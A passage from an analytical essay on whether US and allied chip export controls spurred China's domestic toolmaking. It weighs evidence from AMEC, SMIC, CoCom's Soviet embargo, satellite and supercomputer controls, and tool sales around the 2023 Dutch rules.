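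Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (CSIS, 2026) puts China's public spending on its chip industry since 2014 at about $150 billion. Yet it reports that Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls, mainly because customers did not want their machines. Their share rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, and is now 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition.

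American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) predicts that by 2028 every new fab in China will be able to run with half its tools made domestically, which nobody in the industry would have believed in 2022. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich write in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American rules have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for that study.

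Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from one of its critics, Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024). When the United States barred its companies from supplying ZTE in April 2018, Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. In 2019 YMTC, which makes flash memory, began to remove American inputs from its supply chain because it feared a ban, although no significant American control applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, according to Nikkei Asia.

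YMTC's later history supports the backfire argument less. The United States blacklisted the company in December 2022, and Allen counts flash memory among the industries in which controls reversed Chinese progress. Three years of preparation did not prevent a setback for YMTC, but the company has since kept operating without American tools, according to American Affairs.

### Plans and funds before the controls

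Allen replies that China wanted its own tools long before the United States began its campaign. China's 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. In September 2015, a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the national industrial programme, set numerical targets. The percentages in the table are shares of the Chinese market.

| Target set in 2015 | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 percent of equipment for 90–32 nm from Chinese makers before 2020 | Almost certainly missed: Chinese makers had at most about 15 percent of the whole tool market |
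| 50 percent of 90 nm lithography machines before 2020 | Missed: in 2021 Khan found no fab using SMEE's scanners for mass production |
| 30 percent of equipment for 20–14 nm before 2025 | Unclear: the 35 percent share in 2025 covers all nodes |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 | Missed: SMIC began testing one in 2025 |
| Chinese EUV machines before 2030 | A prototype in 2025, with no working chips by that December |

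The 35 percent share may not have beaten the 2025 target, although Shivakumar and colleagues say it did. The 30 percent target that Allen quotes was for 20–14 nm equipment, and Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains were probably in older nodes.

Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under President Biden, agrees with Allen. He told The Wire China in 2026 that China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. He was defending his own policy, but the 2015 targets support his claim. American Affairs calls it a mistake to say that China has always aggressively pursued self-reliance, at least in chips. The two views are compatible because ministries wanted Chinese tools, but fabs cared more about how good the tools were than where they came from.

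In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which invested in AMEC the following year. But very little of the fund's early money went to tools and materials. Until recently the government put most of its resources into chip manufacturing and assumed it could keep buying Western technology, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025).

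Much more money is available now. The Big Fund's third phase has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and a venture fund launched in late 2025, with a horizon of 15 to 20 years, aims to mobilise up to a trillion yuan for chips, AI and other advanced technology. China wanted to build its own tools before the controls, but it gave toolmakers far more support afterwards. An earlier ban could plausibly have brought some of that money forward.

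### Did progress follow the controls?

Allen finds no pattern of China advancing most where the United States denied it the most technology, as would be expected if denial were the main driver of its progress. He cites a September 2024 review by the research firm Bernstein, which expected China to beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but said it might miss those for equipment and materials. He thinks the technical and commercial difficulty of each field explains this difference better than the controls do.

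Solar cells are his best comparison. The United States never restricted the machines that make them, and China now dominates both the cells and the machines. These machines resemble simpler versions of chipmaking tools, and the Chinese company Naura makes both kinds. Electric cars are a similar case. Tesla began a major push to manufacture in China in 2018 and trained local suppliers, who now also serve its competitors. More than 95 percent of the parts used at its Shanghai factory come from China.

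These cases show that China can take over an industry even when its access to foreign technology isn't restricted. Nobody knows how fast Chinese solar toolmakers would have advanced under a ban, so the cases don't rule out that a ban would have had an effect. Allen himself warns against drawing confident conclusions from them.

His figures for chipmaking tools are more direct. In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 3.2 percent of the world's equipment and 9.6 percent of what fabs in China bought, though Bernstein put the second figure at 15 percent. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015, before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had caused the boom, it should have started later. However, the eight companies do not include SMEE or Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which were doing some of the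 most determined work.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, even on the higher estimate for 2023. This fits less well with Allen's suggestion that Chinese interest in local tools was already near its maximum by 2022 and that new controls could therefore add little.

Chinese fabs still buy many foreign machines. From 2020 to 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Joanna Chiao, an analyst at TrendForce, told Electronics360 that equipment controls had hindered China in precision technologies such as wafer manufacturing, but that it had done well in several other fields.

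### Wanting tools and being able to make them

Allen thinks the controls of 2018 to 2020 increased China's desire to replace foreign tools without reducing its ability to do so, because Chinese toolmakers could still buy American parts and hire American experts. The controls of 2022 and 2023 made both much harder.

A ban could give Chinese toolmakers more chances to test their machines but make each test slower. Suppose a new machine needs 20 rounds of trial and repair in a working fab. If reluctant fabs allow one round a year, the work takes 20 years. If a ban makes fabs desperate enough to allow four a year, it takes five years. But if the ban also cuts off foreign parts and advice, so that each round takes three times as long, the work takes 15 years. If each round takes five times as long, the work takes 25 years, which is longer than it would have taken without the ban.

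The numbers are invented, but the two effects are real. The answer for 2010 therefore depends on whether toolmakers lacked willing customers more than they lacked parts and expertise, which varied by type of machine.

### Etching tools as a test

Etching is a good test because the United States restricted exports of the tools and China learned to make them anyway. American companies needed a licence to sell China plasma etching machines designed for features of 65 nm or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) reports that their trade association, SEMI, told the government in July 2014 that Chinese companies made machines just as good.

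American officials visited an etching-tool maker in China, almost certainly AMEC, and a foundry that used a Chinese etching tool. In February 2015 the Commerce Department announced in the Federal Register (2015) that China could get enough comparable tools from its own suppliers to make the control ineffective. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) allowed sales of the tools, and of the software and technology for making them, to civilian customers in China without individual licences. The department dropped the control altogether in 2016.

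The control was probably too weak to explain AMEC's success, even though the case looks like backfire. American officials had approved most applications to sell China chipmaking tools, so AMEC had no protected market at home and had to compete there with Applied Materials and Lam Research all along. It also sold etching machines to TSMC, which could buy from any supplier.

AMEC had a lot of American help. Its founder, Gerald Yin, had spent about 20 years in Silicon Valley, where he worked on etching at Lam Research and Applied Materials. He started the company in 2004 with a group of experienced colleagues and later raised money from American investors, including Goldman Sachs. Applied Materials sued AMEC in 2007, accusing it of using stolen trade secrets, and the companies settled in 2010.

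AMEC also used American parts. In July 2013 the US government made it a trusted customer, which let it import components and accessories for etching machines and wafer-handling systems without individual licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2015). So the United States was restricting sales of American etching tools to China while making it easier for a Chinese competitor to get American parts. In October 2015 the government extended AMEC's authorisation to parts for chemical vapour deposition machines of the type Emcore had not been allowed to sell in 1998. There seems to be no public record of how much AMEC bought this way, so its dependence on these parts is hard to measure.

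Either early package would have hurt AMEC badly, because both are modelled on the October 2022 rule, which cuts Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and technology. In 2010 AMEC was six years old and had far fewer Chinese suppliers to turn to. Yin and several of his senior colleagues were also American citizens, so they might have had to choose between keeping their citizenship and staying at the company. A ban on finished machines alone would have been much better for AMEC, since it would have removed its American competitors without cutting off its supplies.

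SMEE started two years before AMEC, had state backing and faced the same reluctant fabs. Foreign lithography machines also needed export licences. By 2015 AMEC's machines were good enough that the United States changed its policy, while SMEE had sold hardly any scanners for making chips. The two companies had similar incentives, but SMEE probably lagged because scanners are harder to build and China had few engineers who had built one.

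The May 2015 rule also relaxed the control on lithography machines. It lowered the threshold for the smallest printable feature from 95 nm to 45 nm, as the Wassenaar members had agreed the previous December, which left the best immersion scanners outside the control. China could not make comparable machines, so officials could not argue, as they could for etching equipment, that the control no longer worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained instead that the state of the art had moved on.

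### What happened to firms under controls

Economists have measured how Chinese firms responded to several American controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for an early cut-off because it covers 2000 to 2013. In June 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

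The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent in value relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361 percent more patents in the related technologies, but they started from a low base, so the increase was about seven patents a year per hundred firms.

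These results support the backfire argument for the relevant period, but they have weaknesses. The fall in imports is surprisingly large for a rule about military uses, though the researchers note that many exporters avoided any sale that looked legally risky. Some of the telecoms categories on the list also disappeared from the international customs code in 2007, which would exaggerate the fall unless the researchers converted the codes. When they matched firms more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

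The restricted goods included jet engines, machine tools, computers, telecoms equipment and instruments for testing wafers, but no lithography or etching machines. Firms can file many patents without being able to make a product as good as the one they lost access to. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting technological improvement, and sales at the affected firms fell slightly.

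Studies of the Entity List, which restricts named companies, are less favourable to the argument. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not. Being listed reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality. The drop was concentrated in firms that had worked with American inventors and was smaller in firms with a strong record of innovation. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched firms over 2015 to 2022 and found that being listed did not increase research spending.

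Listed firms may have less money for research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing cuts a firm's revenue by 58 percent and its workforce by 33 percent, though most firms survive. The paper also cites several studies that found more patenting or research after listing, so the evidence on listed firms is mixed.

Controls can also reduce the inflow of foreign knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell 12 to 40 percent in the affected fields compared with other fields.

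The findings probably differ partly because the controls restricted different things. The 2007 rule restricted goods but mostly left Chinese firms free to work with foreign engineers, while listing a company also discouraged Americans from working with it. The findings on suppliers are more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents among Chinese firms whose technologies are used in the sanctioned fields, much like the rise among suppliers after 2007. Toolmakers are in the same position when a ban hits fabs, and they gain customers unless the ban also cuts off their own inputs.

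### Which was scarcer in 2010?

Chinese firms could make good etching tools well before Chinese fabs were willing to buy many of them. American officials judged Chinese etching tools comparable to American ones in 2015, yet a decade later Chinese firms had only 40 percent of their home market in etching and deposition. The 2015 judgement did not cover every kind of etching, but fabs were evidently slow to switch even when they had a usable alternative. In 2010, AMEC was only beginning to sell its machines, so an early ban might have made fabs switch several years sooner without making the first good machines appear much sooner.

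The protected market would also have been small. Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2 percent of the world market in 2023, worth a little over $3 billion. In 2010 SMIC's machine budget was at most about $800 million. If SMIC had spent all of it on Chinese tools and the toolmakers had put 15 percent of their revenue into research, they would have had $120 million a year to cover all kinds of machines, less than an eighth of what Applied Materials alone spent on research. The government could have added money more quickly than it could have trained experienced lithography engineers.

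A complete ban would also have made Chinese tools harder to test. Chinese fabs have replaced foreign machines one type at a time. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 percent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, where ASML's scanners print the patterns. Engineers can tell whether a new furnace is causing a fault when most of the line works well, but they may not know which machine to fix if several are unproven. Under the full early package, toolmakers would have had eager customers, but those customers would have been stuck near 65 nm, with few good production lines for developing anything finer.

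The US-only package would have given Chinese toolmakers fewer new customers, because fabs could have turned to Japan and Europe. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino found in *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026) that after the American controls of 2020 to 2023, exports of chipmaking tools to China from other supplier countries rose by an average of 66.2 percent, with increases of 139 percent from the European Union and 65 percent from Japan. Some of this was stockpiling ahead of expected allied controls, but it shows that Chinese fabs turned first to other foreign suppliers. Allen warns that half measures bring few of the benefits of strict controls and nearly all the drawbacks, including Chinese investment in substitutes.

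The enforced two-generation limit would probably have done the least to push China to build its own tools. Chinese fabs had operated under the informal version for years and still bought nearly all their equipment abroad. As long as they expected to get a better foreign machine in a few years, most had little reason to risk buying a Chinese one. Strict enforcement would have made them more anxious, but they could still have bought abroad.

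## What did earlier technology embargoes achieve?

The closest precedent for the full early package is the embargo that the United States and its allies maintained against the Soviet bloc through CoCom from 1949 to 1994. The embargo covered chipmaking machines, computers, telecoms equipment and machine tools, and CoCom's members included nearly all the main suppliers. The Soviet Union built a chip industry anyway but never caught up. Experts have disagreed since the 1970s about how much the embargo contributed to that lag.

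### How much the embargo slowed Soviet electronics

In a 1981 book, the economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, because it helped to delay technical progress. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Both judgements appear in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno's study of CoCom (*Texas National Security Review*, September 2025).

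Mountain's figure is for the whole lead, not just the part that the controls caused. If he was right, the controls can hardly have delayed the Soviet Union by more than five years, and the delay was probably shorter because Soviet industry had many other problems.

The Defense Department later used leaked KGB documents to calculate how much the Soviet Union gained from acquiring Western technology. It concluded that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk by about six years in a decade. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives a similar figure for the end of that period, based on when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

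| Source | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years in microelectronics |
| Mountain | 1978 | 2 to 5 years in electronics |
| CIA | Late 1984 | 4 to 6 years in microprocessors, 3 to 5 in memory chips |
| Defense Department | Mid-1980s | 4 to 6 years in microelectronics |

One estimate for the 1970s shows the lead falling by six years, while Mountain's shows no decline. If the lead did fall by six years, the leaks helped the Soviet Union enormously, and a tighter embargo might have kept it much further behind. The CIA's estimate is the most reliable because it is based on actual products, but it doesn't show how much of the lead the embargo caused. The agency also thought the lead would be at least several years longer if it could include the volume and quality of production.

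### What got through

The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints a CIA report describing more than ten years of Soviet buying and smuggling. Dummy companies in the West bought chipmaking machines and shipped them through several countries to hide their destination. The Soviet Union acquired hundreds of machines this way, for every main stage from preparing wafers to testing finished chips. The CIA thought this equipment, if combined, could meet all the Soviet military's needs for high-quality chips, or half of the country's total needs. Weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using chips in weapons.

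By the early 1980s the total had passed 2,500 pieces of equipment, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). But smuggling had limits. Soviet weapons makers issued more than 3,500 requests a year for particular Western equipment or documents, and the collectors met only about a third of them. Not all the requests were for chipmaking or embargoed goods, but a Soviet engineer who needed a particular Western machine couldn't count on getting it.

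The best-known leak involved submarine propellers. In 1983 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for $17 million, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Norwegian investigators later found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

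When firms in five countries make a machine, an embargo can fail because one government enforces it carelessly. In 2010 only ASML and Nikon made immersion scanners, so a secret sale would have been much harder. Etching and deposition tools had more suppliers, which made them more like the milling machines.

### Why Soviet factories fell behind anyway

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union lagged mainly because it made poor use of the technology it obtained. One example is a memory factory in Yerevan, which a Japanese company built, supplied with extensive documentation and handed over in December 1976. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the low quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The technology was also becoming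 obsolete, as the Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory in the year of the handover.

The CIA found similar problems throughout the Soviet computer industry. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk trying anything new. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and design institutes sometimes produced designs that the factories couldn't make. The CIA also suspected that Soviet microprocessor output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller than that of companies outside the communist world, which shipped over 60 million in 1983. Such low output slowed learning, as it later did at SMIC.

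Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, concluded that these internal obstacles had a far greater effect than any embargo the West could devise. But he saw a clear case for controls in fields where Soviet engineers were already skilled, mostly military ones, because there they learned a lot from foreign technology.

This exception matters for China because a country that can absorb technology loses more when an export control holds. Lind and Mastanduno treat China's ability to absorb technology as a reason to expect less from export controls, which is right for technology that leaks. Without the Yerevan factory, the Soviet Union would have lost eight million bits of memory in those 18 months, while a country able to run the factory at full capacity would have lost 180 million.

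The embargo may also have caused some of the difficulty in absorbing the technology. A smuggled machine comes without the maker's engineers or training, and without a reliable supply of spare parts. That can't explain the trouble at Yerevan, where the sale was legal, but it may explain why thousands of diverted machines did not produce a competitive industry.

### Could China make better use of machines in 2010?

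SMIC trailed the leading chipmakers by about as many years as the Soviet chip industry had. It reached 40 nm about four years after TSMC, while the CIA put the Soviet Union three to six years behind in memory chips and microprocessors. But while Soviet factories sold to customers who had no choice of supplier, SMIC sold most of its chips to foreign companies that could have gone to TSMC or other foundries, so its chips had to work and be competitively priced.

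SMIC also had help that Soviet factories lacked, from engineers it had hired in Taiwan and from the toolmakers' staff. Although it struggled with new processes, it could use imported machines to make large numbers of saleable chips. An effective ban would therefore have set China back more than CoCom set back the Soviet Union. If the ban had also removed foreign engineers, it would have weakened China's advantage over the Soviet Union in using imported machines.

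### How the embargo wore down

CoCom's restrictions tended to expand. In the late 1970s the U.S. Defense Department drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to tighten controls on personal computers, even those with ordinary commercial uses. But members also kept asking for permission to sell restricted goods, and by the 1970s CoCom was granting thousands of exceptions a year.

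The allies' worst quarrel came when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the American ban and fulfil their contracts. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, so the allies had less trade at risk than they do in today's disputes over China.

An early chip ban with a fixed threshold might have run into similar trouble. In 2010 a 45 nm chip was close to the best available, but by 2020 it was ordinary. The allies would have given up a growing business to withhold technology that was losing its military value. Regularly raising the threshold would have kept the ban narrow but let China advance, much as the enforced two-generation limit did. A ban on immersion scanners would have stayed relevant longer, because chipmakers without EUV still need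 them to make 7 nm chips.

### How CoCom treated China

CoCom was at first stricter with China than with the Soviet Union. In 1952, during the Korean War, its members set up a separate committee for China, ChinCom, with a longer list of banned goods. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and other members followed. The United States banned almost all trade with China until 1971.

In the 1980s Washington eased technology controls on China because it saw the country as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The United States opened access to advanced technology for China in 1983 while keeping strict controls on the Soviet Union, according to the Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*. In 1985 CoCom let its members approve exports of 27 categories of goods to China without a full review. Washington stopped loosening the rules after the Chinese army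 killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

Despite the relaxation, China's chipmakers fell further behind the leaders between 1986 and 1994, then caught up quickly after CoCom ended, according to GAO's figures. An opinion article in Asia Times claims that CoCom's end fuelled China's rise by letting in Western technology. The dates fit for chips, but foreign companies also began investing heavily in Chinese fabs in the 1990s, bringing managers, manufacturing processes and customers as well as machines.

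Two state projects help to separate these causes. In 1990 the government approved a new production line for Huajing, a state company in Wuxi, with technology from what became the American company Lucent. Huajing took about seven years to start production, and by then its process was badly out of date. The Shanghai company Hua Hong formed a joint venture with Japan's NEC in 1997 and was making much more advanced chips by 1999. Both projects used foreign equipment, but NEC's staff ran the Shanghai plant. Slow licensing may also have delayed Huajing, since CoCom still existed during the project's first four years.

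Easier access to technology was not enough without people who knew how to use it. But foreign investment also depended on that access, since NEC could not have built a modern fab in Shanghai if the supplier countries had refused to license the machines. China had both during its rapid progress after 1994, so we can't tell from that progress how much each contributed. By 2010 SMIC had experienced managers but still bought nearly all its machines abroad, so a ban would have cut off what China was least able to supply for itself.

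### Satellites after 1999

American satellite controls are more recent and resemble the US-only early package. In the 1990s, American companies sent satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets. Investigators concluded that, after failed launches, two of these companies, Hughes and Loral, had given Chinese engineers advice that could also improve missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list from March 1999, which put them under much stricter rules and in practice ended their export to China.

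European companies took some of the business. A French company, later part of Thales Alenia Space, built the communications satellite Apstar 6 without parts covered by the American munitions rules, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2005. A foreign supplier had taken six years to get around the American ban. But in 2013 the American company Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled electronics without the required licences, and Thales Alenia stopped selling this kind of satellite.

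American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno, who attribute the drop to the controls. They probably overstate the controls' effect. Demand for satellites collapsed after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, and American companies had done especially well from that boom because they built large fleets of satellites for mobile phone services.

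China also built its own large communications satellites. The first of a new design, launched in 2006, failed to open its solar panels. The second, built for Nigeria, lost power in 2008 after about a year and a half. Later ones worked, and China sold several abroad. The controls may have added to the demand for Chinese satellites, but China had been building communications satellites since the 1980s and would almost certainly have continued without them.

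A US-only ban on chipmaking tools around 2010 might have gone much the same way for etching and deposition. Tokyo Electron already made many of these tools, so it would not have needed six years to replace the American suppliers. European satellite makers tried to do without American parts, which suggests that ASML would have turned to Japanese lasers if Washington had pressured it through its American supplier.

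### The supercomputer refusal of 2015

By 2015 China had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, which the National University of Defense Technology had built with Intel processors. The university planned to roughly double the machine's speed that year with newer Intel chips. The Commerce Department refused Intel a licence and in February put the university and three supercomputer centres on the Entity List. The department said the university's machines were believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities.

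In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, became the world's fastest. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test and used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. Many commentators concluded that the American refusal had backfired.

Work on TaihuLight must have started before the Entity List decision. The supercomputer appeared only 16 months afterward, and designing a new processor and building a supercomputer around it normally takes several years. Its designers had been working on this family of processors since the 2000s, and in 2011 they had completed an earlier supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, with about 8,700 of them. The decision may still have brought the project more money or urgency.

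Tianhe-2 is a better test because it was the machine denied the chips. The refusal delayed its upgrade by at least two years, to about 2018, and led the university to design its own replacement for Intel's processors. Lind and Mastanduno report that the university still obtained other Intel processors despite the ban, and they quote Gregory Allen's view that the ban did nothing to stop sales through shell companies.

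It is unclear who manufactured TaihuLight's processors, because the developers did not name the foundry. Outside estimates usually put the chips at 28 nm. SMIC had only just started making 28 nm chips, whereas TSMC had years of experience with them and could still legally serve most Chinese designers. TSMC made processors for Phytium, another Chinese supplier of supercomputer chips, until the United States put Phytium on the Entity List in 2021. Either foundry would have used foreign machines. TaihuLight therefore shows that China could design a powerful processor, but not that it could manufacture one.

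The chips also had weaknesses that the speed record did not show. TaihuLight was slower than Tianhe-2 on a second test, which depends more on moving data between memory and processors.

A supercomputer needs few wafers. If each TaihuLight processor measured 500 square millimetres and half of them worked, a wafer would yield about 56 good chips, and the machine would need about 730 wafers. That is about three days' production at SMIC's estimated 28 nm output in early 2020. Even if an early scanner ban had left SMIC with only a few immersion machines, it could have made enough chips for a record-setting supercomputer, but not for tens of millions of phones.

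## What have the controls since 2018 done to China's chipmaking?

The Dutch government blocked EUV scanners in 2019, before any had reached a Chinese fab. It began to restrict immersion DUV scanners only in September 2023, when Chinese fabs already had many. China had a few immersion scanners in 2010, so a ban that year would have fallen between these two cases. The results since 2019 are therefore the best guide to what an early ban might have done.

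| | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| First Dutch restriction | 2019, on all machines | September 2023, on newer models |
| Production machines already in China | None | Probably more than 100 |
| Production machines in China in 2026 | None | Probably more than 300 |
| What Chinese fabs could buy instead | Immersion DUV | Older immersion models |

### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC was making simple 7 nm chips for bitcoin mining by 2021, three years after TSMC started 7 nm production. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC had made the phone's processor, a much more complex chip, with an improved 7 nm process called N+2. N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's first 7 nm process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TSMC's process didn't use EUV, so the Dutch ban did not stop SMIC from following it.

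TSMC then used EUV to reach 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in 2022 and 2 nm in late 2025. SMIC advanced much less. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, found that SMIC had made the phone's Kirin 9030 processor without EUV, using a new process called N+3. A TechInsights analyst, quoted by Tom's Hardware, wrote that N+3 was still "substantially less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, and that he expected serious yield problems.

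In June 2026 SemiAnalysis compared the Kirin 9030, which SMIC made, with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a denser version of its 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The two processes have about the same transistor density, but SMIC needs far more multiple patterning to reach it, and its process is less mature and costs more. This comparison is about the closest available to a controlled experiment because TSMC could buy any machine it wanted, though the companies also differ in experience and money.

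SMIC needs the extra patterning because of the limits of its scanners. The tightest wiring on N+3 has a pitch of 32.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware, or a half-pitch of about 16 nm. An EUV scanner can print that in roughly one pass. An immersion scanner can reach a half-pitch of only 20 nm even with double patterning, so SMIC has to divide the pattern further. Intel, which had access to every tool on the market, used quadruple patterning for similar wiring at its 10 nm node and was about three years late.

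SMIC's phone processors on its N+2 process came five years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips, and those on N+3 came about five years after TSMC's N6. SMIC had been about four years behind at 40, 28 and 14 nm. If it had stayed four years behind, it would have started 5 nm production in 2024. In mid-2026 N+3 was still China's most advanced process, so the delay at 5 nm is already about two years and growing. Losing access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is probably the main cause, but the US also put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020, and SMIC's first use of EUV might have gone badly anyway.

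### How many advanced chips China makes

SMIC does not publish its 7 nm yield. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. There seems to be no equally good figure for late 2026.

Estimates of output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Some of Huawei's earlier output was made outside China. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had produced more than two million pieces of silicon for Ascend chips, ordered through companies that hid Huawei's involvement. Each 910C uses two, so that stock could supply up to a million chips.

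Even 600,000 AI chips a year would need few wafers. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and a wafer has room for about 80 such pieces. At a 40 percent yield, 32 of them work, enough for 16 chips. Huawei would need 37,500 wafers a year, or about 3,100 a month. If one scanner can support 1,800 wafers a month at 7 nm, as estimated earlier, two scanners would be enough.

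China has far more than two scanners, yet manufacturing still limits its AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Huawei has 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity this year and the AI chip designer Cambricon has 11 percent, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward its next AI chips but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

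The number of scanners in China is a poor measure of how many AI chips it can make, partly because SMIC makes phone processors on the same production lines. To make more wafers, SMIC also needs more etching, deposition and inspection machines, and its advanced fabs can't legally buy American ones. AI chips also need fast memory, and the United States has restricted exports of it to China since December 2024.

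The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, according to an estimate in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). In November 2025, McGuire estimated that the best American AI chips had five times the performance of the best Chinese one.

### How warnings helped buyers stockpile

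American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an outline agreement on tool controls in January 2023. The Dutch government announced its plans in March, and its rule took effect in September. ASML could still ship machines it already had licences for until the end of the year, so Chinese fabs had almost a year after the January agreement to buy machines.

The table shows what ASML and the American company Applied Materials sold in China. Most of the figures come from their annual reports, but ASML's 2025 share comes from AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV*. Applied's financial year ends in October.

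| Year | ASML's sales in China | Share of ASML's sales | Applied's sales in China | Share of Applied's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €2.7 billion | 15% | $7.5 billion | 33% |
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% | $7.3 billion | 28% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% | $7.2 billion | 27% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% | $10.1 billion | 37% |
| 2025 | about €11 billion | 33% | $8.5 billion | 30% |

ASML's Chinese sales more than doubled in 2023, the year of the new rule. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, attributes part of a surge in the third quarter to last-minute buying before the Dutch and Japanese controls. He adds that fabs would not have rushed to buy foreign machines if Chinese ones could have replaced them. Some of the 2023 deliveries also filled older orders, because ASML had been short of machines in 2021 and 2022 and had met fewer than half of its Chinese orders.

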